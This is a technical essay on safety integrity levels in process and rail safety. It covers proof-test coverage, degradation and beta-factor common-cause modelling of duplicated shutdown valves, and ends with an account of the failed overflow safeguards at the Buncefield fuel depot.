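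This does not strictly break the IEC rule, which concerns elements within one function, and process engineers multiply the risk reduction of separate layers in the same way. But the allocation reaches a SIL 4 rate without any function developed to SIL 4, so it depends heavily on the two functions being independent. They are not independent if they share a speed sensor. EN 50129 gives a control function and its protection function as an example of a pair that does not qualify as independent.

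Fast detection makes the problem worse. The two channels that fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour are each too unreliable even for SIL 1, yet with a detection time of one hour their combined failure rate is lower than SIL 4 requires. In the accompanying paper, Cozzarin (2017) objects to adjusting the detection time to lower the SIL, because this addresses only random failures, not systematic ones. The objection seems right, and is a good reason to decide the SIL from the function's role before calculating what redundancy can achieve.

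### Rates that are hard to observe

Engineers can calculate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from component failure rates, but confirming it in service requires very long failure-free operation. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, put the failure-free operation needed to justify a SIL from experience at 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure is about 34,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for a fleet of 1,000. They report that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice, so assessors have to rely on analysing the design.

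In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, the retired engineer Short tried to test SIL 4 against experience. Short counted 7.1 × 10⁸ equipment hours of service across on-board train control units and four makes of interlocking, with no known accident caused by their failure. Cautiously assuming one accident gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A SIL limits dangerous failures, most of which do not end in an accident, so accident figures alone do not show whether a system meets its SIL. Since hardly any data on dangerous signalling failures are public, Short estimated the ratio of failures to accidents from cases where trains passed red signals. In Britain, about one in 500 potentially dangerous cases led to an accident between 1992 and 2001. If there are between 100 and 1,000 dangerous failures per accident, the evidence supports a dangerous failure rate of only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which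 is the SIL 2 band.

Short could count only part of the equipment in use, so the result does not show that SIL 4 equipment performs at SIL 2. With plausible guesses for the rest, such as axle counters and trackside units, the estimate falls to about 10⁻⁸, the upper limit for SIL 4. It also assumes that wrong signals cause accidents about as rarely as drivers who miss a red signal. Suppliers and railways rarely publish their records of dangerous failures, which could replace both the guesses and this assumption.

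## A shutdown valve over twenty years: proof testing and degradation

The shutdown function on the separator tank depends on an inlet valve that stays open for years and must close when the pressure rises. Signalling equipment can often detect its own faults quickly, but normal plant operation does not show whether an open valve has seized.

Engineers call this a *dangerous undetected failure*, a fault that disables a safeguard and stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook of field data mainly from Norwegian oil and gas installations, estimates that automatic diagnostics catch only 5% of a shutdown valve's dangerous failures. Companies therefore rely on *proof tests*, in which technicians operate the valve at regular intervals and repair any fault they find.

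### From a failure rate to a PFDavg

Suppose the valve has a constant rate of dangerous undetected failures, λ, of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in 57 years. Technicians test it every year, so the test interval τ is 8,760 hours. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives the PFDavg from the way the failure probability changes between tests. Just after a perfect test, the probability that the valve has failed is zero. It then rises in almost a straight line to λτ, or 0.0175, just before the next test, and drops back to zero once the technicians have repaired any fault. Over several years the graph looks like the teeth of a saw. A demand can come at any time, so the PFDavg is the average height of a tooth, which is half its peak:

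PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2

The division by two also makes sense for a single fault, which is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests and so stays hidden for half the interval on average. Multiplying the failure rate by this average hidden time gives the fraction of time the valve is out of action. The straight line is an approximation, which Lundteigen considers adequate when λτ is below 0.1. The exact curve gives 0.0087 for this valve, compared with 0.0088 from the formula.

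A PFDavg of 0.0088 is in the SIL 2 range. If the company tests the same valve every two years, the PFDavg doubles to 0.0175, which is in the SIL 1 range.

Even with yearly tests, the complete function may not reach SIL 2, because the sensor and the logic unit can fail too. One of Lundteigen's examples uses failure rates of 10⁻⁶ per hour for a sensor and 10⁻⁷ per hour for the logic unit. At those rates, a function with one of each and this valve has a PFDavg of about 0.014. The designer could add a second valve, but it would help less than multiplying the two valves' failure probabilities suggests, because some failures would affect both.

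The formula also assumes that demands are rare compared with tests, so that technicians usually find a fault before the valve has to act. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate times the test interval should be much less than one. The separator has one demand in five years and a yearly test, so the product is 0.2.

Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes IEC 61511 as requiring companies to calculate the test frequency for the system as installed, although manufacturers often recommend a yearly test. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance describes two strategies. Some companies design the equipment first and then calculate the longest interval that still achieves the SIL. This reduces testing but encourages designs at the weak end of the SIL range. Others choose one interval for the whole plant and select equipment that achieves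 the SIL at that interval.

### Faults that the test misses

A real test rarely reveals every fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons. Testing would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Other tests would expose workers to pressure or toxic material, or are impossible while the plant is running. Sometimes the test method is inadequate.

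Ottermo and colleagues attribute 45% of dangerous shutdown valve failures to valves that do not close, 40% to valves that close too slowly and 15% to valves that leak when closed. A technician who watches the valve reach its closed position, but does not time it or check for leaks, could therefore miss more than half of the dangerous faults.

Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021) gives a formula that accounts for this. If C is the share of faults that the test reveals, known as the *test coverage*, and L is the valve's lifetime, then

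PFDavg ≈ C × λτ / 2 + (1 − C) × λL / 2

Suppose the yearly test reveals 90% of faults and the company never renews the valve in 20 years. The first term is 0.0079 and the second is 0.0175, so the PFDavg is about 0.025. The 10% of faults that the test misses contribute more than twice as much as the other 90%, because they can stay hidden for up to 20 years.

The table compares this case with some alternatives. In the table, L ends at a full renewal because renewal removes the faults that the test cannot find.

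| Test interval | Faults revealed | Valve renewed | PFDavg | SIL range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | – | 0.0088 | 2 |
| 2 years | 100% | – | 0.0175 | 1 |
| 1 year | 90% | After 20 years | 0.025 | 1 |
| 1 month | 90% | After 20 years | 0.018 | 1 |
| 1 year | 90% | Every 5 years | 0.012 | 1 |
| 1 year | 90% | Every 2 years | 0.0096 | 2 |

Testing monthly instead of yearly would take twelve times the work and still leave the valve in the SIL 1 range. To keep it in the SIL 2 range for 20 years without renewal, the yearly test would have to reveal more than 99% of faults. The 20-year average also does not show that the valve gets steadily worse. Its average probability of failure on demand rises from 0.0088 in the first year to 0.042 in the twentieth.

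The separator just met its target of one burst in 10,000 years with a shutdown function at a PFDavg of 0.01 and a relief valve that fails one time in 20. If the shutdown function's PFDavg is 0.025 instead, the separator bursts about once in 4,000 years and misses the target. The calculated PFDavg depends heavily on the proof test coverage, which is difficult to measure. Ottermo and colleagues relied partly on expert judgement for their coverage values. Estimating the coverage at 95% instead of 90% would reduce the calculated PFDavg by a third without any change to the valve or the test.

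### Partial-stroke tests

Fully closing the valve stops production, and some plants shut down only every few years. Between shutdowns, technicians can do a *partial-stroke test*, moving the valve part of the way and back while the plant keeps running. The test shows that the valve is not stuck, but not that it closes fully or seals tightly.

HSE illustrates the effect with a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures per year. With a full test every four years, its PFDavg is 0.016 × 4 / 2, or 0.032. A partial-stroke test every three months can reveal a stuck valve or a solenoid that does not release it. Together these account for 0.009 failures per year, and the more frequent testing reduces their contribution to PFDavg to 0.001. The remaining 0.007 failures per year are revealed only by the full test and contribute 0.014, so the total is 0.015.

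The partial tests more than halve the PFDavg, but even hourly partial tests would not bring it below 0.014. HSE also applies its rule about demands to the longest interval, so in this example demands should be much less frequent than once every four years.

### Bypasses, repairs and mistakes during testing

Technicians often have to bypass part of a function to test it without shutting down the plant. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* (Lundteigen and Rausand) counts this downtime separately from hidden failures because staff know the function is unavailable and can take other precautions, such as watching the pressure themselves. A bypass of eight hours a year makes the function unavailable for about 0.1% of the time, which raises the valve's failure probability by a tenth.

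A forgotten bypass is much worse. If it stays in place for a month, the function is unavailable for 8% of that year, nearly ten times the valve's PFDavg, and nobody takes precautions during that time. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, recommended in a 2008 guideline that operators log bypasses continuously.

Tests can also cause faults, through wear or human error. Suppose that after one test in 500 the technicians leave the valve unable to close, and nobody notices until the next test. This adds 0.002 to the PFDavg whatever the test interval, because each test is another opportunity for the same mistake. The addition is enough to move the valve tested yearly from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1. At the Buncefield fuel depot, a switch left inoperable after testing did not work when it was needed.

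Repair time is usually negligible in the calculation, but only if the company repairs the valve promptly or stops the process. If the plant runs for six months while waiting for a spare part, the wait adds another 0.0088 to the probability that the valve is out of action when a demand comes, doubling it.

### Wear and the constant failure rate

So far the calculation has treated a 20-year-old valve as no more likely to fail in the next year than a new one. Lundteigen compares this to assuming that people's chance of dying doesn't depend on their age. Engineers often describe failure rates with a *bathtub curve*, which is high at first because of manufacturing and installation defects, then roughly flat, and rises again as parts wear out. The flat section is a reasonable model for electronics but is less suitable for a valve, which can corrode, erode or collect deposits.

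In practice, engineers assume a constant failure rate over a few years, estimate it again for the next period and replace the equipment if the rate keeps rising despite maintenance. Even with perfect yearly tests, the example valve leaves the SIL 2 range if its failure rate rises by only 14%, to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If wear raises the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the PFDavg is 0.022.

Wear is another reason to be careful about extending the test interval. SINTEF warns that a component may begin to wear out before the next test, and that material can build up in the seat of a valve that is normally open.

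### Failure rates in the field

Ottermo and colleagues collected records of 1,846 shutdown valves at ten facilities between 2006 and 2019. In 92 million hours of service, the operators found 248 dangerous undetected failures. The handbook's estimate of the rate of these failures is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, up from 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ in its 2013 edition. With perfect yearly tests, the 2013 rate gives a PFDavg of 0.0083, in the SIL 2 range, and the newer rate gives 0.0101, just inside SIL 1. Both rates exclude the solenoid or pilot valve that triggers the main valve, so the whole assembly's PFDavg would be higher.

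The estimate would be about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ if every failure counted equally. Two facilities had disproportionately many failures, typically because of a repeated systematic cause or doubtful classification. The handbook gives them a quarter of the normal weight. This makes the average more representative of other plants, but a company cannot be sure that its plant will avoid such problems.

Rates at individual facilities ranged from 1.1 to 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would give PFDavg values between 0.005 and 0.03 with yearly tests. Rates also varied with valve size. Valves of up to one inch failed at 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and those above 18 inches at 7.0 × 10⁻⁶.

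Manufacturers' failure rates can be much lower than those from field data. For one model of pressure transmitter, Lundteigen compares the manufacturer's rate of 0.032 to 0.041 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with a handbook average for all pressure transmitters of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 48 to 63 times higher. A transmitter tested yearly would be in the SIL 3 range at the manufacturer's rate and in the SIL 2 range at the handbook's. Manufacturers often exclude failures caused by installation and use, and they hear little from customers after the guarantee expires. Their rates are useful for comparing products, but IEC 61511 requires reliability data based on field experience with similar devices in a similar environment.

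### Updating the rate and the test interval

*Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Håbrekke, Hauge and Lundteigen, 2023) describes how a company should check its design assumptions against experience. Maintenance staff first record each failure, how they found it and, if possible, what caused it. A specialist then classifies the failures as dangerous undetected, dangerous detected, safe or non-critical, and uses the dangerous undetected ones to update the failure rate. SINTEF's 2008 edition suggests classifying failures every year and recalculating the rate every three years. Much of this work is still manual, according to *Industry 4.0 for the Process Industry* (2023), and the quality of the result depends on what technicians write in their reports.

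A single valve with the assumed failure rate has about a 70% chance of never failing in 20 years, so its own history is of little use for estimating the rate. Engineers therefore combine the records of comparable valves. Even then, there may be too few failures for a reliable estimate, and they combine the new data with the original assumption:

updated rate = (a + x) / (b + T)

Here x is the number of dangerous undetected failures and T is the total hours in service of all the valves. The constants a and b set the weight given to the original assumption. Engineers calculate them from the assumed rate λ₀ and a more pessimistic rate λ₁, using b = λ₀ / (λ₁ − λ₀)² and a = b × λ₀.

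In Lundteigen's example, the assumed rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same as for the valve above, and the pessimistic rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶. This gives a = 4 and b = 2 million hours, so the assumption counts as much as four failures in two million hours of service. A plant then finds one failure among 35 valves over three years, which is about 920,000 hours of combined service. The updated rate is 5 / 2.92 million, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The new data alone would have given 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, but one failure is weak evidence for such a large change.

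SINTEF's 2008 edition changes the test interval in inverse proportion to the failure rate, then rounds it towards the old interval to a standard length such as 9, 12 or 18 months. The new interval must be between half and double the old one, and no longer than 36 months. For these 35 valves, the calculation gives 14 months, so the interval stays at 12. With four failures instead of one, the updated rate would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the PFDavg 0.012. The interval would then fall to nine months, which would bring the PFDavg back to 0.009.

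The guideline requires stronger evidence before a company doubles or halves an interval. To double it, the observed rate must be less than half the assumed rate, and its entire 90% confidence interval must be below the assumed rate. In SINTEF's example, 800 smoke detectors had two failures in two years when the company expected 11, which was enough to double the interval. To halve it, the observed rate must be more than twice the assumed rate, and its entire confidence interval must be above the assumed rate. The 35 valves would need five failures in three years, against fewer than two expected, before the company had to halve the interval. SINTEF calls this approach conservative, but requiring strong evidence delays the response when the equipment may be worse than expected, so it is cautious only when the company wants to test less often.

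The guideline also limits an optimistic designer's influence on the result by never using a pessimistic rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for field equipment. Without this minimum, an initial assumption of 10⁻⁸ per hour could outweigh operating experience until the equipment had accumulated about 10,000 years of service.

More frequent testing can lower the PFDavg of unreliable equipment, but it does not make the equipment fail less often. At the worst facility in the handbook, with a failure rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, tests every three and a half months would bring the PFDavg down to 0.0088. Each valve would still fail about once in 17 years, though technicians would find the failures sooner. If several valves fail because of sand in the flow, or several transmitters because of the same calibration error, SINTEF recommends finding and removing the cause instead of testing more often. The Bureau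 of Indian Standards guidance advises companies to consider a different type of sensor if one keeps failing its tests.

### Changes that require a new assessment

A proof test checks whether the valve still does what its designers specified, but it cannot show whether the plant now needs something different. Retests of AI safeguards have the same limitation.

The demand rate may change. If the pressure in the separator starts to rise too high once every two years instead of once every five, the tank will burst 2.5 times as often, even if the valve is just as reliable. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance therefore tells companies to review the demand rate periodically and adjust the required SIL if necessary.

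If demands exceed one a year, the relevant measure changes from PFDavg to PFH. For a single valve, the PFH is its dangerous failure rate, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range however often technicians test the valve. According to a white paper from the Norwegian university NTNU, the choice between the two measures can affect how often a company tests a function.

Changes to the plant or the shutdown function can also invalidate the original analysis. Suppose an engineer raises the pressure at which the function acts, to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. The valve then has less time to close before the pressure reaches the tank's limit, so it may be too slow even if it passes the same test as last year.

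*Management of change* is the procedure for catching such problems before anyone makes the change. Lundteigen describes its main purpose as finding any reason not to go ahead. The procedure covers set points, software updates, new equipment and changes to procedures, including the test interval. A new set point or a transmitter with a different measuring range may require the company to repeat part of the hazard analysis.

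For software, the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance recommends analysing how a change could affect the unchanged parts of the system. Engineers then verify the new version offline and validate the modified parts before putting them into service. They can limit the verification to the changed code only if they can clearly separate it from the rest. They must also check that they are installing the correct version with the correct settings.

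IEC 61511 adds *functional safety assessments*, in which independent assessors judge whether the work so far is adequate. Lundteigen lists five stages. The first two take place during design and are optional, though they can prevent expensive corrections later. The third is mandatory before start-up. The fourth is also mandatory and is repeated during operation, for example every five years. The fifth prepares for dismantling the system.

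These assessments differ from audits, which mainly check whether staff followed procedures. An auditor could confirm that technicians tested the valve every year for 20 years, but an assessor should also ask whether the test would have revealed a leak and whether the valve still closes fast enough for how the plant now operates.

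## Duplicated valves offshore: common-cause failure and the credit for redundancy

The shutdown valve with yearly tests has a PFDavg of 0.0088, so it fails on about one demand in 114. Suppose the company installs a second valve of the same model in the same pipe, so that either one can stop the flow into the separator. Both valves have 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, and technicians test them on the same day each year. The pair's calculated PFDavg depends heavily on the method:

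| Method | PFDavg of the pair | One failure in | SIL range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two averages | 0.00008 | 13,000 demands | 4 |
| Average the joint probability over the year | 0.0001 | 9,800 demands | 3 |
| Assume that 10% of failures affect both valves | 0.00096 | 1,040 demands | 3 |

The first method wrongly multiplies the two valves' average failure probabilities, which gives (λτ)²/4 for a test interval τ. At a time t after a test, each valve has failed with probability λt, so both have failed with probability (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. This is a third higher than the first method's result because the two probabilities rise together and peak just before the next test.

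The third method allows for *common-cause failure*, the failure of several safeguards or channels from one shared cause. Shared causes then make up 91% of the pair's PFDavg, and the second valve reduces the PFDavg by a factor of nine instead of 114. The pair is barely in the SIL 3 range, so almost none of the PFDavg that SIL 3 allows is left for failures of the sensor and the logic unit.

### The beta-factor model

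The third result comes from the *beta-factor model*, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model splits each valve's failure rate λ into a shared part, βλ, where β is the beta factor, and an independent part, (1 − β)λ. For two valves, either of which is enough,

PFDavg ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

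With β at 10%, the first term is 0.00008 and the second is 0.00088. The second term is the single-valve formula multiplied by β, because a shared fault disables both valves as if they were one.

More frequent testing therefore helps less than it would if the valves were independent. Testing both every six months reduces the first term to a quarter but the second only to half, so the PFDavg falls to 0.00046. Halving β instead lowers it almost as much, to 0.00053, without any extra tests.

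The company could also keep the yearly tests but stagger them, testing one valve in January and the other in July. Technicians would then find within six months any fault that disables both valves, and repairing either valve would let the pair stop the flow again. This gives a PFDavg of about 0.0005 if the test reveals the fault and the repair removes its cause. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) comes with spreadsheet formulas for both test schedules. The formulas use separate common-cause factors for faults that diagnostics detect, faults that diagnostics miss, and faults that remain because the proof test is incomplete.

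### Groups of three or more

The basic form of the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel in a group, so a third valve would reduce the PFDavg only from 0.00096 to 0.00088. In practice, a shared cause often disables only some channels.

The Norwegian PDS method, which SINTEF developed, multiplies the common-cause term by a correction factor. Its 2013 version assumes that if a shared cause has disabled two channels, a third fails with them half the time. For three valves, any one of which can stop the flow, the factor is therefore 0.5, and the PFDavg is 0.00044.

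Designers often arrange three sensors so that the function acts when any two of them detect high pressure. This prevents one faulty sensor from shutting down the plant, but the group fails if two sensors fail. Each of the three pairs contributes 0.5β, and the case where all three sensors fail contributes another 0.5β. The total is 2β, so the correction factor is 2.0, four times as high as for the three valves. The basic model uses the same common-cause term for both arrangements.

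In another model, shared causes are shocks that hit the whole group and disable each channel with a fixed probability. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, that probability is 0.2, so all three channels fail in 0.8% of shocks and at least two fail in 10.4%. The shared term therefore differs by a factor of 13 between the two arrangements, instead of four. The rate of shocks is hard to estimate because engineers would also have to count shocks that disabled no channels.

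### Why components fail together

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) draws on about 12,000 maintenance notifications from three to four years of operation at six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. SINTEF researchers reviewed the notifications with specialists from each facility, looking for similar components that had failed at about the same time for the same reason.

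A common-cause failure has a *root cause* and a *coupling factor*, the shared feature that exposes several components to that cause. For example, sand in the flow can be a root cause, and the placement of two similar valves in the same pipe is a coupling factor. A company can act on either one, for example by filtering out the sand or by moving one of two pressure transmitters to another section of pipe.

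Some of the failures came from a shared design or identical parts. On one facility, all the emergency shutdown valves on the risers (the pipes that carry oil and gas up from the seabed) had oxidised gaskets and a defective spring. They closed at normal pressure but not at low pressure, when they were supposed to close. Elsewhere, 11 valves were designed to open when they lost power, although their function required them to close.

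Maintenance caused other common-cause failures. Two fire dampers, which stop fire and smoke spreading through ventilation ducts, had wrongly mounted actuators, probably because the same technicians fitted both at the same time. Because of a faulty test procedure, at least one gas detector was miscalibrated, and possibly about ten more.

Shared supplies are another common problem. Leaks in compressed-air tubing caused ten failures of blowdown valves. In an emergency, there would not have been enough air to open all the required valves.

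During a fire-triggered shutdown at one facility, several emergency valves closed too slowly. All of them used the same hydraulic power unit, which technicians had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues argue that analysts should ideally include such a unit in the calculation as a separate component. Otherwise, a general beta factor may hide a known shared part.

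Companies did not always look for the cause of a failure. Six dampers on one air inlet failed a test, and the same six failed again two years later. Technicians sometimes operated slow valves repeatedly until they closed fast enough, then put them back into service. A valve treated this way passes the test, but the cause of its slowness remains and may also affect its neighbour.

### Beta factors from field data

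Hauge and colleagues recommend much higher beta factors than SINTEF's 2013 handbook. The table counts dangerous undetected failures.

| Equipment | Components | Undetected failures | Failures in shared events | β, 2013 handbook | β, 2015 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 228 | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 458 | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
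| Relief valves | 2,356 | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The recommended factors are lower than the raw shares. For shutdown valves, the raw share is 24% (68 of 279 failures), but a few large events dominate that figure. Three design problems account for 36 of the 68 failures.

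The study's example of level transmitters shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Of 54 failures, 13 occurred in three shared events, which involved nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives 24%. Counting each event as only two failures gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. A third method estimates the chance that, when one transmitter fails, another particular transmitter in its group fails with it. This gives 18% if every group contains nine transmitters, but the records did not show the actual group sizes. The study recommends 15% for all process transmitters.

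For shutdown valves, the same three methods gave 24%, 10% and 16%, and the researchers chose 12%. They gave most weight to the third method and adjusted its result by judgement.

Most shutdown valves work alone, so the study based these figures on simultaneous failures of valves in different functions rather than on pairs in the same pipe. This could overstate β for a pair. But two valves in one pipe have the same fluid, temperature and probably maintenance schedule, which could make a shared failure more likely. The study also left out failures with the same cause if they were found in different test intervals, and it did not try to include failures in which one component's breakdown damages another. The 12% is therefore a rough guide, but it is better evidence than the older values, which came mainly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry.

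The 2021 handbook by Ottermo and colleagues cites the same field study for its updated beta factors but uses 8% for shutdown valves. For the pair, the choice matters:

| β | Source | PFDavg of the pair | Improvement over one valve | SIL range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2013 handbook | 0.00053 | 17 times | 3 |
| 8% | 2021 handbook | 0.00079 | 11 times | 3 |
| 12% | 2015 study | 0.0011 | 8 times | 2 |
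| 40% | Worst facility in the 2015 study | 0.0035 | 2.5 times | 2 |

The pair falls outside the SIL 3 range once β exceeds about 10.5%, although it still has the hardware fault tolerance that SIL 3 usually requires.

Estimates of β for shutdown valves ranged from 5% to 40% between facilities, and some facilities had no shared failures in certain equipment groups. Shared failures are so rare that a company cannot easily tell where its own plant falls in this range. Even ten years without one would justify only a modest reduction in β, according to Hauge and colleagues.

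### Scoring a plant with a checklist

Since most plants have too little data of their own, engineers often estimate β with a checklist. Annex D of IEC 61508-6 contains one for hardware, with 37 questions in the following groups:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Separation of the channels | 5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 |
| Complexity, maturity and experience | 6 |
| Analysis and feedback of failure data | 3 |
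| Procedures and human interface | 8 |
| Competence, training and safety culture | 2 |
| Control of the environment | 3 |
| Environmental testing | 1 |

Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, or between 0.5% and 5% for logic units. Even a plant with the worst possible answers therefore gets a β of 10% for its valves, which is lower than the 12% that the 2015 study recommends as an average.

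Humphreys's 1987 checklist allows a β of up to 30%. It grades eight factors from worst to best and divides the total score by 50,000 to get β. Procedures have the greatest weight, and improving them from the worst grade to the best reduces β by six percentage points. The same improvement in physical separation reduces it by almost five. Hauge and colleagues question whether 30% is too high for modern equipment, although their data include a facility at 40%.

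Rausand and Lundteigen also report that designers find many of the IEC checklist's questions ambiguous and that the standard does not explain the scores. They add that the checklist gives little incentive to make a single improvement, because the table converts ranges of points to values of β, so better answers to one or two questions may not change β.

*Diversity*, the use of different technologies, designs or teams, receives high credit in the checklist but can have disadvantages. With more types of device on a plant, technicians work on each type less often and may make more mistakes. Hauge and colleagues consider diversity valuable for measuring liquid level, where no single method works well if the fluid's density changes, but see less benefit in using it for valves and pressure transmitters.

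Their alternative is a separate checklist for most types of equipment, with weights based on the failures in the study. For shutdown valves, design has a weight of 45%, operation and maintenance 35%, and the environment 20%. The user rates the defence against each problem. The rating multiplies that problem's weight by 3 if there is no defence, 1 if the defence is average, 0.5 if it is better than average, and 0.1 if the company has documented that it works well.

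In the study's example, a plant has verified that its valve actuators are strong enough under all foreseeable conditions, which reduces one weight from 5% to 0.5%. It has no routine for adjusting test intervals in response to failures, which raises another from 3% to 9%. The adjusted weights add up to 79%, so β falls from 12% to 9.5%. This moves the pair of valves from the SIL 2 range back to SIL 3, although three of the 20 answers were still provisional. The checklist draws attention to specific problems, but a company should be cautious about claiming a higher SIL based on such small differences.

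### Dependence between protection layers

The beta factor for the two valves is used in the calculation for one safeguard, the shutdown function. In a LOPA table, it changes the number in that function's column. It does not account for a cause that disables both the shutdown function and the relief valve listed in the next column.

The separator only just met its target with a shutdown function that fails on one demand in 100 and a relief valve that fails on one in 20, a combined probability of 0.0005. If 5% of the shutdown function's failures come from a cause that also disables the relief valve, such as deposits that plug both the sensor connection and the valve inlet, the combined probability rises by 0.05 × 0.01, or another 0.0005. The separator then bursts about once in 5,000 years instead of once in 10,000.

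The multiplication is still valid if the team's figure for the second layer is the probability that the relief valve fails when the shutdown function has already failed. In this example, that probability is about 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 20. A test of the relief valve alone cannot reveal this difference. The same problem arises with two AI monitors that share a model.

Foord and colleagues trace IEC 61511's emphasis on independence between layers to a 1996 American standard. IEC 61511 requires companies to assess whether common-cause and dependent failures between layers, and between a layer and the ordinary control system, are unlikely enough compared with the integrity the layers must achieve. The assessment may be qualitative or quantitative, and it must consider independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes. Norwegian petroleum regulations similarly require "sufficient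 independence" wherever a company needs more than one barrier.

Analysts usually begin by listing what each layer needs in order to work, such as sensor connections, power, hydraulic pressure, a flare line and a maintenance crew. If an item appears under two layers, either the design has to change or the calculation has to include the shared item. If data are available, the analyst can add the item's failure to a fault tree as a separate event that disables both layers. Rausand and Lundteigen do this for two pressure sensors, with one event for a plugged common connection and another for miscalibration.

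Analysts can add a beta factor to account for shared causes that they cannot list individually, but the model was designed for identical channels. When failure rates differ, a common approach is to apply β to their geometric mean, which works only if the rates are similar. For example, if one safeguard fails at 10⁻⁸ per hour and another at 10⁻⁵, the geometric mean is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A β of 10% then gives a shared failure rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is impossible because it is about three times the total failure rate of the more reliable safeguard.

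Adding another safeguard of the same kind does not remove the dependence. In seven of the 11 shared events among relief valves in the 2015 study, valves close to each other, for example on the same vessel, failed the same test or demand. In another, the exhaust lines of five valves were plugged. A LOPA team that credits two such valves with a factor of ten each claims a hundredfold reduction. With the study's β of 11%, the second valve would reduce the failure probability by less than a factor of nine, even before considering anything both valves share with the shutdown function.

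## The Buncefield fuel fire: credited safeguards that were not working

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, had two devices to stop it from overflowing: a level gauge with alarms, and a high-level switch with its own sensor. Neither worked on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield* (2011) gives the official explanation, which the COMAH Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency) could publish only after the criminal cases had ended.

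At 18:50 the evening before, petrol began to flow through a pipeline into the tank, which could hold 6 million litres. The gauge stuck at 03:05, and the control room display showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. There was no wind, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted staff. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

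More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, but the explosion happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The Construction Index's *Buncefield safety failings identified* (2011) puts the economic cost at £894 million.

### Typical credits and actual condition

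The official report mentions no LOPA for Tank 912. The credits below are estimates of what an analyst might have given, based on the limits in IEC 61511 and on companies' later analyses of similar tanks.

| Safeguard | Typical credit | Condition on 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | Fails dangerously once in 11 years | Stuck |
| Gauge alarms and supervisor's response | Fail on 19% of demands | Silent, because they used the stuck gauge |
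| Emergency stop button | Fails on 40% of demands | Never connected |
| High-level switch with automatic shutdown | Fails on 3% of demands | Disabled |
| Containment walls | None against an explosion | Leaked during the fire |

If the gauge sticks, its alarms cannot be credited. The switch is then the only remaining safeguard, and the table's figures imply an overflow about once in 370 years (11 ÷ 0.03).

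### The gauge, its alarms and the supervisors

The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. That is about 50 times a year, whereas analysts typically assume once in 11 years. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because many of these faults did no harm before someone noticed them. But an analyst who knew about the faults could not have defended the usual figure.

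Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. The site's electronic defect log did not include the 14 faults, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

All three of the gauge's alarms, set at successively higher levels, depended on the same reading. A later version of the gauging system could have warned staff that the reading was not changing while the tank was filling, but the site had not upgraded.

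The supervisors had two and a half hours to notice the fault themselves, during which about 1.4 million litres would have entered the tank at a flow of 550 cubic metres an hour. However, they relied on the alarms to tell them when to act. Their single screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others. Another site controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors could not see its flow rate, so they did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

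The supervisors were also overworked. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and they worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes totaling 84 hours in seven days. On the night of the accident, they seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. An error probability of one in ten would have been optimistic under these conditions.

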